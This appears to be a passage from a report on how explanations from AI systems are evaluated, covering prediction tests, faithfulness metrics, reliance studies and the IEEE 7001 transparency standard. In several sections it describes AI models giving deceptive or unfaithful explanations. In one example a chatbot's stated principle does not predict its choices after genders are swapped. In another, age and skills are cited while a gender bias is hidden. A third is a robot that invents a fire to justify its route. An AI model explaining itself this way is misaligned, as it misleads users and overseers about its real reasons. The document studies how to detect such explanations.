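### Predicting what the system will do

An explanation that reveals how a system decides should help an observer predict what the system will do in similar situations. To test this, researchers show an observer a decision and ask them to predict what the system would do in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it.

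Suppose observers are right 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them. The rise is 15 percentage points, but the most it could have been is 40, so the explanations close 37.5% of the gap to perfect prediction:

(0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Dividing the rise by the largest possible rise makes it easier to compare tests of different difficulty. A rise from 90% to 96% is only 6 points, but it is 60% of the possible 10. A negative result means the explanations made predictions worse.

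Mayne and colleagues used this test on 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained their answers. For most of the datasets, the researchers paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer for the second record, with and without the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of records.

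Every model's explanations helped, closing between 11% and 36.5% of the gap. They helped most on questions about diabetes (42.8% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6%). But some explanations did harm. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, and up to 15% for the smallest, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and said it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

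A gain in prediction doesn't prove that an explanation came from the process that made the decision. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The substitutes closed 28% to 33% of the gap, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations, a consistent but small difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. So a model with no access to the system it was explaining could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, perhaps because the models weigh the evidence in similar ways. Including an outside model's explanation in the test, as in the introspection experiments, would show a builder what the system's own account adds.

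The models' randomness also limits the score. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so even a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have closed only 77.8% of the gap. Its explanations closed 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The result is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

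### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) evaluated tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reason for a model's answer. They edited facts stored in a language model so that they could be fairly sure of the reason for its answer. For example, they edited one version to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but the explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful only to the first. For that version, a good test should score "She is a researcher" higher than "She is a lawyer".

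One study ran seven tests on two models and four tasks. None of the tests scored above 0.5, the level expected from random choice, in every case. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than chance in five of its eight trials.

The version of the prediction test in this comparison scored very low, between 0.005 and 0.077. The scoring formula counts a tie as a failure, and a test with only a few possible scores will often tie. This version also asked the observer to predict the answer to the original question. Both explanations about Rihanna lead to "No" on that question, so the observer's prediction can't distinguish between them. Asking what the model would say to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" could distinguish between them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the version with changed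 questions that Mayne and colleagues use, but they are a good reason to prefer graded scores, such as the change in an answer's probability, to pass or fail.

The comparison is limited because the models were small and the edits often seemed to fail in the task about capital cities. When an edit failed, the researchers couldn't be sure which explanation was faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that training a model to do better on one faithfulness test didn't consistently improve its results on others, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Builders should report which test they used, and shouldn't train the system on the test they use to judge it.

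Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that the existing tests aren't suitable for language models' self-explanations at all. Most of these tests change the input and watch the output, and their paper makes three objections:

- Language models are random, so the answer may change even if the input doesn't.
- They are sensitive to wording, and removing a comma can change an answer. A tester may think that the missing fact made the difference when it was the missing comma.
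- They may ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training. Some still judge whether a review is positive after a tester has removed every word that expresses an opinion.

They add that rewritten questions can look unnatural, or contain patterns that a model could exploit to pass the test.

The first two objections are reasons to improve the experiments. A tester can run each case many times and include, for comparison, a change that should not matter. If removing the jam report changes the car's decision in 70 of 100 runs, and rewording the report changes it in 15, the report's content clearly matters. *Walk the Talk?* already repeats its questions, though a language model rewrites them. Mayne and colleagues use real records in most of their tests, which avoids artificial questions. The third objection partly supports testing, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge: if a model's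 explanation attributes its answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation is probably unfaithful.

They do not discuss the prediction test, and they propose that researchers also judge explanations by whether they improve people's decisions. This is a sensible addition, but it can't replace faithfulness tests, because they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their objections are much weaker for a planner or a set of rules, because testers can usually rerun these from exactly the same state.

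### Satisfied, trusting or better informed?

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they like it. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), for example, compares explanations by ratings of trust and satisfaction. These ratings help a designer choose between wordings, but they can't show whether a user knows what the robot will do next.

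In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) showed that how much people like an explanation can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming their state pension. After each of ten practice problems, one group read a useful explanation, for example that someone likely to live a long time should claim late to get higher monthly payments. Another group read an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. A third group saw only the right answer. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help.

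| Explanation | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Useful | 2.52 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| None | 2.87 years |

People who had read useful explanations did significantly better than those who had read empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the software. The difference in error between useful explanations and none wasn't quite significant, although the useful ones led to significantly higher bonus payments for correct answers. An empty explanation is a good control for this kind of study, like a placebo in a drug trial. If the real explanation does no better, people are responding to getting an explanation and not to its content.

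People's ratings of their own understanding can be just as misleading. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to identify the goal, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing.

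| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image with the influential areas highlighted | 22.5% |

For all four types, people's ratings of how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. People given descriptions of the next action were less accurate when they felt more confident.

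Ratings and understanding sometimes agree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people who received explanations were more satisfied and also much better at identifying why an agent had run into trouble (86% against 33% in one scenario). But people can also rate an explanation highly without understanding the agent better, so only an objective test can show whether a high rating reflects understanding.

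### Knowing when to overrule the system

Trust is useful only when the decision being trusted is correct. Correct reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a study has to include mistakes by the system and report separately how often participants correctly follow it and how often they correctly overrule it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference. If the advice were right 80% of the time, the share of cases in which people correctly followed or overruled it would still rise from about 64% to 67%. Any message that made people agree more often could produce this rise, so it doesn't show that their judgement improved.

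Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters of them also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the styles made people more accurate. Neutral explanations led people to follow the predictions significantly more often, and a further analysis suggested that much of the increase came when GPT-4o was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

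Explanations helped much more in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the entrance test for US law schools. People were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with only its answers, while the model alone was right 60% of the time. A likely reason is that people can check a logical argument from what is on the page, whereas nobody can check from a short description whether a student will pass. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes. They also gave these explanations the highest ratings for clarity and trust.

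A passenger who hears about a jam five kilometres away, much like someone predicting a student's grade, has little to check the explanation against, and it may help to provide something. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment which found that explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but that citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. The car could similarly show the traffic report and its time. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that measures which make people stop and think can also reduce excessive reliance, but that people tend to like them less. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings might therefore remove those that prevented excessive reliance.

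People also need to notice when an update has made a system worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct an agent in a simple grid world and then judge whether the updated agent was better. People tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They judged the updates more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the results differed most, especially if the update had made the agent worse.

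### Explanations that fit the listener but not the facts

An explanation can satisfy its recipient *because* it departs from the facts. Software can learn to produce such rationalisations from the reasons people give while doing the same task. If a delivery robot waits at a kerb because of a fixed ten-second timer, the software might output "I was waiting for a gap in the traffic", which most pedestrians would accept. A tester could show that this is false by clearing the road of traffic, since the robot would still wait ten seconds. Such rationalisations are harmless for a game character, but a real robot shouldn't present them as its reasons.

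White lies are a particular risk in model reconciliation. The method normally allows only corrections that agree with the system's own model. Without that rule, the software could choose whatever belief makes its plan look best, and a false explanation may be shorter than a true one. Suppose the rescue robot needs three true corrections to justify its route, but the false claim "The east wing is on fire" might work just as well. The commander would accept the route and could even predict the robot's next moves correctly, so neither a satisfaction survey nor a short prediction test would reveal the lie. The commander might also send firefighters to the wrong place. Checking the claim against the building would expose the lie, which is one reason to test accuracy separately.

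Even a well-meant lie of this kind is unsafe, because the system can't know what else the person will do with the false belief. Lies can also be more effective than the truth. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

Omissions are harder to catch, since every sentence in an explanation may be true. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. In both cases it cited the applicants' age, skills and character and never mentioned gender, so an employer who read only the explanations would have no reason to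 suspect bias.

Every useful explanation leaves something out. The omission makes the explanation false when the recipient draws a wrong conclusion from it about something that matters to them. A tester can check this by supplying the missing fact and seeing whether the recipient changes a decision or a prediction. Suppose a car says, "I'm taking this exit because the tank is low." It can leave out the exact fuel level, because few passengers would act differently if they knew it. But if several exits have filling stations, and the car chose this one because its manufacturer earns a commission there, the explanation is misleading, because a passenger who knew about the commission might ask for a cheaper station.

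Simplified wording can also turn a true reason into a false one, as when the car at the junction reports an emergency vehicle that doesn't exist. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model can leave out or invent causes when it puts technical explanations into plain language. They recommend a fixed output format and a verification step. Testers should therefore check the sentence the recipient sees as well as the data behind it.

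### What standards and the law ask for

The most relevant standard is IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, from the engineering organisation IEEE. It appeared in March 2022 and is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). It applies to robots and vehicles as well as to software such as medical diagnosis systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001 A Proposed Standard on Transparency*, describe the draft, which distinguishes five groups with different needs:

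- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- investigators of incidents and accidents
- lawyers and expert witnesses

The standard sets out five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes these levels as measurable and open to objective assessment. Users, for instance, need a simple way to find out what the system is doing and why. A buyer should ask which level a system meets for each group, because a robot with an excellent data recorder for investigators may give its user almost no information.

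An assessor can fairly easily check that pressing a robot's "Why did you do that?" button produces an explanation, but needs the tests described above to find out whether the explanation is faithful, accurate and understood. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the standard also excludes transparency between systems, which would leave out the wind turbine that explains itself to the wind park's controller. The standard does cover how the parts of one system interact, such as the three components of the self-driving car.

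Leue and colleagues report an analysis which found that the rules in the European Union's AI Act are so abstract that it is hard to derive explainability metrics from them. So a buyer who wants a measurable guarantee will probably have to put it in the contract. The contract could require, for example, that the system name the planted cause in at least 95% of 300 test cases, make false claims about its surroundings in no more than 1%, and enable users to overrule it in a stated share of the cases where it is wrong.
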